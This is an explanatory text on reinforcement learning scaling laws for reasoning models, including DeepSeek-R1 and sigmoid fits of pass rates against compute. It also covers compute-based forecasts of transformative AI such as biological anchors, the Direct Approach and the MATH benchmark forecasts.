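OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish its method, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and skipped instruction tuning because they suspected that examples of human reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Each training step then had four parts:

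1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A fixed prompt asked for the reasoning first and the final answer after it, each inside its own markers.
2. A program scored the answers by simple rules. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code on a set of tests. Answers also earned a reward for using the requested format. Nothing in the score depended on the reasoning.
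3. The algorithm compared each answer with the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make better-than-average answers more probable and the others less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a small KL penalty kept the model from changing too abruptly.

For the comparison, DeepSeek gave every answer an "advantage". If answer *i* has the reward $r_i$,

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

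Suppose all 16 answers use the right format and 4 are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote among its answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

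*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

The improvement was large but narrow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and it scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval, a test of general replies. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, which also used written examples and preference rewards. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, but its AIME score of 79.8% was hardly higher than R1-Zero's, so training on checkable rewards had already produced most of the mathematical ability.

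### A sigmoid in place of a power law

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law that predicts the results of such training. They measured the pass rate, the average share of attempts that solve a problem, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after an amount *C* of reinforcement learning compute, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. Going from a tenth of the total gain to nine tenths takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is 81 times for *B* = 1 and about 10 times for *B* = 1.92.

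For one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted values were *A* = 0.610, *B* = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542 GPU-hours. With an assumed starting pass rate of 30%, the equation gives:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 27% | 38.3% |
| 2,542 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 5,000 | 79% | 54.4% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 58.9% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 60.4% |
| 40,000 | 99.5% | 60.8% |

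The doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 4.5 percentage points, and the doubling from 20,000 to 40,000 adds 0.4.

The sigmoid is closer to the laws for loss than it looks. When *C* is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the remaining distance to the ceiling is approximately

$$A - R(C) \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^{B},$$

a power law plus a constant, like the Chinchilla equation. But the exponent is about ten times larger. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, doubling the compute removes 12% of the reducible loss, while here it removes up to 74% of the distance to the ceiling. Pretraining approaches its limit so slowly that the fitted runs never get near it. Reinforcement learning can use up most of its possible gain within a single experiment.

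| | Power law for loss | Sigmoid for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Loss on held-out text | Share of attempts that solve held-out problems |
| Limit | Irreducible loss, set by the text | Ceiling, set by the model, the problems and the recipe |
| Effect of doubling compute | Removes about 12% of the reducible loss | Removes up to 74% of the distance to the ceiling |
| Where the points come from | Many models of different sizes | One model at successive moments of its training |
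| Longest forecast | About 10,000 times the fitted compute (GPT-4) | About 3 times the fitted compute |

Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of 53,000 mathematics problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 100,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 45,000.

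An ordinary power law fitted to the same half of the long run did worse. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when the earliest part of the data was left out. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the run levelled off near 65%.

This is still a much easier forecast than the one OpenAI made for GPT-4, which used only smaller models. Khatri and colleagues extended a curve from the first half of the same model's run, and researchers can do this for pretraining too, after about a third of a run. The constants they report for this run also imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point. The second half added less than 5%. The test therefore confirms that the curve flattens where the sigmoid predicts, but it doesn't show that someone could have predicted the ceiling early in the run.

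### What moves the ceiling

A better recipe cannot remove the irreducible loss in pretraining, but Khatri and colleagues found that the recipe can change the performance ceiling in reinforcement learning.

Their clearest example is numerical precision. In this kind of training, some processors generate the answers and others adjust the parameters. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities, and small discrepancies can distort it. When Khatri and colleagues computed the network's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

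A ceiling also means that some improvements can't be expressed as effective compute, the usual measure of progress. The recipe with a ceiling of 0.52 would never reach a pass rate of 0.60, so no multiple of its compute would match the fix.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best options they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. The table shows how changes to that recipe affected the curve.

| Run | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | *B* | Ceiling *A* |
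|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed improvement at first but led to better final results. A developer who compared recipes after a few thousand GPU-hours would have chosen the wrong ones. The larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute, so starting from a better base model helped more than training a weaker one for longer.

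These ceilings have a margin of error and appear to depend on the whole training recipe. Khatri and colleagues put the uncertainty in *A* at 0.02, based on the variation among three repetitions of the standard run. With the rest of the ScaleRL recipe in place, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without the precision fix, although Scout did worse. Most other single changes also left the ceiling within the margin of error and mainly affected speed. One improvement can apparently make up for the lack of another.

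The limit also depends on the problems used for training. The model trained repeatedly on the same set, and the equation assumes that this set doesn't change. A larger or harder set might raise the limit. Progress on held-out problems from the set did not always carry over to other tests. With small batches, scores on other tests stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

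### How far the curves extrapolate

Cheng and others at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at predictions on tests outside the training collection. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained a second copy on the same problems and 5,000 programming problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, at almost twice the compute. One curve was the sigmoid. The other was the straight line

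$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a chosen reference amount of compute. This is the kind of line that OpenAI had drawn for o1.

The straight line and the sigmoid both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often impossible to tell apart, but they diverged afterwards. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects began to level off, as the sigmoid predicts. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for programming and planning, where scores moved erratically during training. Average scores were also easier to predict than scores on single tasks in Gadre and colleagues' work on pretraining.

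Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why both formulas fit. They treat reasoning as two stages, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and assume that training mainly changes the choice. In this simplified picture, either formula is a good approximation over a limited range of compute, so a close fit over a short range is poor evidence for or against a ceiling.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested longer forecasts on small agents instead of language models. The agents played two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their average game score did not follow a predictable curve, because a game's designers can give any number of points for an achievement. The researchers replaced it with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. They compared every pair of agents on the same game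 levels and counted the higher score as a win.

Each tenfold increase in compute raised the Elo rating by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the compute should therefore outscore its predecessor about 80% of the time. The group fitted this trend on runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The predicted win rate was off by about 6 percentage points at 10¹⁸ FLOP and too high by about 11 points at 10¹⁹. The 10¹⁹ FLOP agent still set a record in Craftax, scoring 54.0% of the maximum, up from 20.6%.

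Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argue that such laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. They cite Craftax, where a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped when they discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward. Because they were replacing a skill instead of adding one, the larger network had no advantage, and the smaller one could practise more with the same compute. In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining on fixed text, each change in the agent's behaviour changes what it experiences next.

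The reversal shows that a smooth overall trend can hide irregular stretches. But the trend in Craftax resumed and gave useful forecasts at a thousand times the compute, so the reversal doesn't rule out prediction. Zheng and colleagues conclude only that a single universal law may not cover every environment.

### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

The sigmoid describes reinforcement learning from a fixed base model, so a company can't use it to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. An experiment that varied both in a large language model would be very expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead.

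The researchers treated moves as text, with four tokens per move, and pretrained Transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people had played online. The models then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, which serves as a chain of thought made entirely of chess moves. Finally, they trained on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning, earning a reward only if they found every move of the solution. The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on models of four sizes.

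With *N* for parameters, *D* for pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ for reinforcement learning compute, their law is

$$R = f\big(L(N, D)\big) + g(N, D)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

*L* is the pretraining loss from a Chinchilla-type equation. The function *f* converts *L* into the pass rate at a reference compute of 10²⁰ FLOP, and *g* is the gain from each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The law is a straight line because most runs were too short to show where they would level off.

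Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher pass rates after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. As reinforcement learning continued, the correlation between the models' ranking by loss and their ranking by pass rate rose from 0.93 to 0.99. The loss therefore predicted performance after long reinforcement learning better than performance before it, which suggests that some of the mismatch between loss and test scores comes from abilities that a model has not yet learned to use. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, similarly found that several measurements of a 7-billion-parameter language model before reinforcement learning predicted how well it would play chess afterwards.

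Shen and colleagues used their law to estimate how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With little compute, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model finds too few solutions to learn from. The best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget. It rose from 5% to 32% in experiments with the 20-million-parameter model, and the fitted law gives about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Pretraining should still roughly follow the Chinchilla proportions.

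If language models behave the same way, DeepSeek's 3.75% was low, and companies had good reason to increase it. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. But the percentages from chess are unlikely to apply directly to language models, which learn far more varied material. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They pretrained versions of it on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and those with more pretraining again reached higher pass rates and improved faster. Because they used only one model size, they couldn't check the rest of the law.

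### Whether the training creates new abilities

Instruction tuning raised the question of whether post-training teaches abilities or only elicits them. For reinforcement learning, the debate centres on pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If training only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, the base model's pass@*k* should catch up with the trained model's when *k* is large enough.

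Yue and colleagues reported this result in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with a few attempts, but with many attempts the base models solved as many or more. An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 1,024 attempts |
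|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 100% (rounded) |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has more than quadrupled the average success on a single attempt, yet the model can no longer solve the second problem at all.

Another group replied in the same year with ProRL, a study of unusually long reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. The ProRL team reported that the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Also in 2025, Yuan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failures on others.

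Another objection is that a base model that guesses widely gets credit for lucky hits. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that the comparison can change when researchers also check whether the reasoning is correct.

In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, training most often raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. The effect also depended on the training data. On a set of programming contests, of the version trained only on mathematics and the version trained on both mathematics and programming,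 one improved and the other got worse.

The group also sorted each model's answers to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 answers per question. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster.

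Those strategies may not have been new to the model. If it uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, there is a 44% chance that the strategy won't appear in any of 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in their two-stage model, training can increase the number of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common. Better results at 1,024 attempts therefore don't establish that the model learned to do anything it couldn't do before.

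Chess allows a closer look because researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. Shen and colleagues tested whether training merely sharpens a model's existing move probabilities. They raised each probability to a fixed power and rescaled the results. For example, squaring 60%, 30% and 10% and rescaling gives 78%, 20% and 2%. This kind of sharpening never changes the order of the moves, and it explained the trained models only moderately well.

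On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it also lifted some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which strengthening existing preferences can't do. But it reinforced wrong moves on hard puzzles too. This mixture helps explain why larger models improved on single attempts while their success with 16 attempts stayed flat or fell slightly. More pretraining often raised the 16-attempt score more than using the same compute for reinforcement learning.

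The model would still occasionally try a move with a probability of 4%, so these results support elicitation in the strict sense. But a long solution may require several such moves in a row, and four moves at 4% each come up together about once in 400,000 attempts. Training that makes the whole sequence likely therefore gives the user a practical ability that sampling from the base model would not. The evidence also doesn't suggest that discovery is unlimited. Shen and colleagues' chess models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

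Both sides of the dispute agree that the base model strongly affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. But reinforcement learning can make rare strategies common, so a few attempts with a base model are a poor basis for forecasting how well it could perform after training.

### The cost of further gains

Toby Ord estimated from the o1 plots that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to bring the same improvement as 100 times more inference compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning reportedly used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. From that starting point, a company could increase reinforcement learning about 27 times before it used as much compute as pretraining. An increase of 10,000 times would take 375 times as much compute as pretraining.

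Part of the inefficiency arises because each answer gives the algorithm little information. In pretraining, the model has a correct next token to learn from at every position. In DeepSeek's method, an answer of perhaps ten thousand tokens receives a single correctness score, which doesn't identify the good steps. The model also has to generate every answer before it can learn from it.

Epoch AI doubted Ord's figure partly because better training methods can change the slope, and later studies support this. Shen and colleagues found steeper slopes for models with more pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues found that the training recipe affects both the speed of improvement and the ceiling. An estimate taken from o1 therefore may not apply to a model with a better base and recipe.

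The sigmoid also suggests that Ord's estimate could be too optimistic. He assumed a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In the worked example above, going from 1,500 to 15,000 GPU-hours adds about 22 percentage points, but the next tenfold increase adds only 1. Near the ceiling, more compute adds almost nothing, so progress depends on raising the ceiling with larger models, longer answers, better algorithms or different problems.

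### The supply of suitable problems

Pretraining can use almost any text, but this kind of reinforcement learning needs questions of suitable difficulty and a reliable way to check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of DeepSeek's work, lists the checkable problems in its reinforcement learning data.

| Kind of problem | Number | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares the final answer with the correct one |
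| Programming contests | 17,000 | Runs the code on hidden tests |
| Bugs in real software | 8,000 | Runs the project's tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option |
| Logic and puzzles | 15,000 | Compares the answer or option |

These 88,000 problems are a tiny set compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. A program can verify a proof written in a formal language, but most proofs are in ordinary prose.

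Checkers also take work to build. Programming contests often don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had one of its models write programs that generate test inputs for about 7,700 contest problems. DeepSeek used correct solutions to remove faulty tests and incorrect solutions to find tests that catch mistakes. Without that second step, a model could earn rewards for programs that don't work.

Even a correct check of the final answer can reward bad reasoning. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. In Dionisopoulos and colleagues' chess experiments, models that first learned to name the best move directly became the strongest players after reinforcement learning, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves.

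The problems must get harder as the model improves. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, all 16 answers in a group are wrong 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 0.1%, this happens 98% of the time. Problems that are too easy have the same defect, so Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. A successful run therefore uses up its training material, and someone must write harder problems and a way to check the answers, although for some puzzles a program can do both.

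Slow checks are another limit. Testing a change to a large piece of software takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3. For writing and open-ended questions, no rule can identify a good answer, so DeepSeek had to return to reward models trained on preferences. It used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could raise the reward without improving the answers.

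## What forecasters took from the scaling laws

Since 2020, forecasters have used scaling laws to predict when AI systems will be able to do most human work. The equations don't give a date, so all these forecasts add assumptions about which abilities a lower loss will bring.

### The law and the hypothesis

The most important of these assumptions is the scaling hypothesis, the claim that more of the same training will eventually produce general intelligence. This goes well beyond any equation for loss. The writer Gwern Branwen argued for it in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI presented GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that can grow, they only need to train ever larger versions on varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Branwen thought DeepMind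 held a weaker version, in which researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind, such as memory or exploration, and can then scale it up.

The essay connects loss to intelligence through the errors a model still makes. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. People reach about 0.7. Near that level, most of the remaining errors are rare and involve facts, logic or people's intentions. For example, always choosing the right pronoun for someone called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A tiny fall in loss can therefore reflect a large gain in understanding.

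Branwen admitted that this reasoning had long felt like a magic trick. Learning logic from text might have required more text than exists, or a model might have used all its capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3 convinced Branwen that the approach worked in practice. But Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and added that nobody else seemed to know either.

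The essay also makes an error that shows how easily people misread losses. It concludes that the loss halved from GPT-2 (about 3.3) to GPT-3 (1.73), but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3 in nats, so the fall was about 25%, though the two figures come from different test texts.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's 2022 follow-up, concluded that the hypothesis was holding up. The original essay had also imagined a much larger pretrained model at the centre of an agent that learns thousands of tasks, including programming, by reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Branwen added a note saying that this had roughly happened. The later success of reinforcement learning therefore fits the essay, but it isn't strong evidence that scaling up pretraining would have been enough.

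### Four steps from compute to consequences

To get from a scaling law to a claim about the world, a forecaster has to argue for four things.

| Step | What the scaling laws contribute |
|---|---|
| Compute will grow | Nothing, since this depends on money, chips and electricity |
| Loss will fall | An equation that has predicted well for a fixed training recipe |
| Abilities will follow | Some support for average scores on known tasks, little for new abilities |
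| The abilities will matter | Nothing |

Even the first step is less certain than a smooth trend suggests. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5. For the third step, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* extended the benchmark scores of the eight GPT-3 models to larger models, and warned that the equations for loss don't directly give benchmark scores.

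Researchers still dispute the last step. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle could keep superintelligent AI from having transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the company Zyphra said that AI has repeatedly mastered something people expected to be decisive, such as chess or hard mathematics, with only modest effects. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times more productive, because its weaker abilities slow the work down. Millidge nevertheless doubted that AI would stay excellent on benchmarks and disappointing elsewhere.

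### Three forecasts based on compute

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, then projected hardware prices, budgets and algorithmic progress. As Epoch AI explains, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

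No scaling law specifies how much compute transformative AI needs, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years. All animal brains throughout evolution performed around 10⁴¹. Other estimates assumed a neural network comparable to the brain and used the relation between model size and data in existing networks to estimate how much training data it would need. These estimates depended heavily on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. If feedback takes a minute instead of a second, the required compute rises 60-fold.

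Cotra assumed that future methods would gradually reduce the compute required. Her framework did not separately account for methods that improve answers after training, such as long chains of thought. She assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being far too low. Her median date was 2052, according to a summary of her report, and in 2022 she changed it to about 2040.

It is too early to score Cotra's forecast date. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model did not transform the economy. This counts against the lowest anchor, but Cotra had given that anchor little weight. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the method as a way to set limits on the date, and it could hardly do more with 17 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors.

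Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) uses scaling laws to put an upper bound on the compute needed, based on a target loss instead of a comparison with the brain. The target is how well a model must predict text before an expert can't distinguish its writing from a person's over, say, the length of a scientific paper. A model that reached this target could do the expert's written work.

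If a model's loss is $\epsilon$ nats per token above the irreducible loss, an ideal judge gains about $\epsilon$ nats of evidence from each token. Starting from even odds, the judge is 90% sure after about

$$\frac{\ln 9}{\epsilon} \approx \frac{2.2}{\epsilon}$$

tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla equation, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 nats above the floor, so the ideal judge would need only about 14 tokens. Writing a 10,000-token paper that passes would require an $\epsilon$ of 0.00022. Human judges need more text than an ideal one, but it is hard to say how much more. The table uses the same equation to show how much this matters. The figures illustrate the method and are not Epoch's own.

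| Text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Training compute required |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 10 times as much | 1.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 100 times as much | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a tenfold change in an uncertain assumption about human readers changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 400,000. The calculation also extends the equation far beyond any training run and requires knowing the loss floor almost exactly.

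With its default inputs, the interactive model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. Epoch AI warned that the model's outputs were not its authors' all-things-considered view, and *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which first presented the approach, called it very speculative. New methods could only make AI arrive sooner than the bound. That reasoning still holds, but it limits how informative the bound is. For example, reasoning models solve hard mathematics problems without first learning to write text indistinguishable from a mathematician's.

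Many forecasters rejected the model's conclusion even when it used their own estimates. In a 2022 tournament organised by Karger and colleagues, participants predicted some of the model's inputs. With figures from superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and with figures from AI experts it gave 65%. Asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75% and the experts at 16%. They probably doubted that lower loss would lead to greater abilities, and that those abilities would have the predicted consequences, more than they doubted that compute would grow.

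In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added about another half. Together they would be equivalent to ten times more compute each year. He separately counted gains from methods outside pretraining, which he called "unhobbling". These methods remove obstacles that keep a model from using what it has learned, for example by giving it tools, training it to follow instructions or letting it think for longer. Based on all three sources of progress, he considered it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

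Of the three forecasts, his dealt best with methods that did not exist yet. He had predicted gains from letting models think longer, and three months after he published, OpenAI previewed o1, which does this. But unhobbling has no unit or equation, so nobody can check whether it is happening at the rate he assumed. The term also implies that the base model already has the abilities that unhobbling brings out, which is disputed for reinforcement learning.

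### The MATH forecasts

The outcome of one smaller forecast is already known. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on MATH by June of each year up to 2025. The record when they made their forecasts was 6.9%.

| Date | Forecast in 2021 | Best score |
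|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8%, already by January |

The last score comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which used it to settle a question Barnett posed in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting one year in* that even the 52% forecast for 2025 had surprised him. Google then announced a score of 50.3% on the day the 2022 forecasts came due.

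Weak incentives don't fully explain the error, although the prizes averaged only about $20 per participant for each question. Steinhardt also paid a group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score. The 50.3% result came four years before that date and was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

Google's Minerva was a version of PaLM trained further on technical text. It wrote out its reasoning, and Google took a majority vote among many answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives scores that partly separate the effect of model size from that of voting.

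| Minerva model | One answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.1% | 25.4% (256 answers) |
| 540 billion parameters | 33.6% | 50.3% (64 answers) |

The small model beat the 12.7% forecast with a single answer, although it had less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. Making the model 68 times larger added 19.5 points to the single-answer score, and voting added another 16.7 points at the largest size. When the forecasters made their predictions, the published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chains of thought or voting, so a forecaster who extended them to larger models would have missed most of what Google did.

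Forecasters in the contest underestimated progress on some benchmarks but overestimated it on another. The best score on MMLU was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%, and the best score on a video benchmark was 75.3%, compared with a forecast of 73.0%. But on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures, the best score was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

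For the following year, Steinhardt published his own forecast and a list of methods that might raise the score. The actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he says he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more text. He guesses that about eight points came from training GPT-4 to write its solutions one step per line, which OpenAI had intended only as formatting.

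The superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' tournament did worse at first, putting the 95th percentile for the 2024 score at only 55% because they had not taken Minerva into account. Knowing about the latest method was more useful here than having a good general forecasting record.

### One scale for many benchmarks

With the record at 94.8%, MATH could hardly register further progress, and a forecaster needs a measure that lasts longer. The pretraining loss does, but developers rarely publish it and it misses the gains from reasoning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model *m* a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$, and fitted

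$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ were 4, a model 0.55 units more capable would score 90%. Two models need not have taken the same tests, because other models connect the tests to each other. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to newer data with different units.

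Among the leading models, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. The capability scores did not use release dates or compute, so the method did not build in this steady rise. The scores also predicted METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. A linear fit to the logarithm of the horizon explained about 85% of its variation, and a year's progress of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times longer.

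Extending either trend includes the effect of new methods, as long as they keep arriving at the past rate. That is an advantage over a forecast from loss, but it gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. A single capability score also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models did better at programming and worse on images than their scores predicted.

### Effective compute

To separate the contributions of scale and better methods, forecasters use effective compute, the compute an older method would have needed. If a new method is *A* times as efficient, then

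$$C_{\text{effective}} = A \times C.$$

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They noted that such figures leave out progress towards capabilities that no earlier system had.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate for language models from their capability scores. They assumed that

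$$C_m = k \ln F + b,$$

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the method. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, each trained by one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

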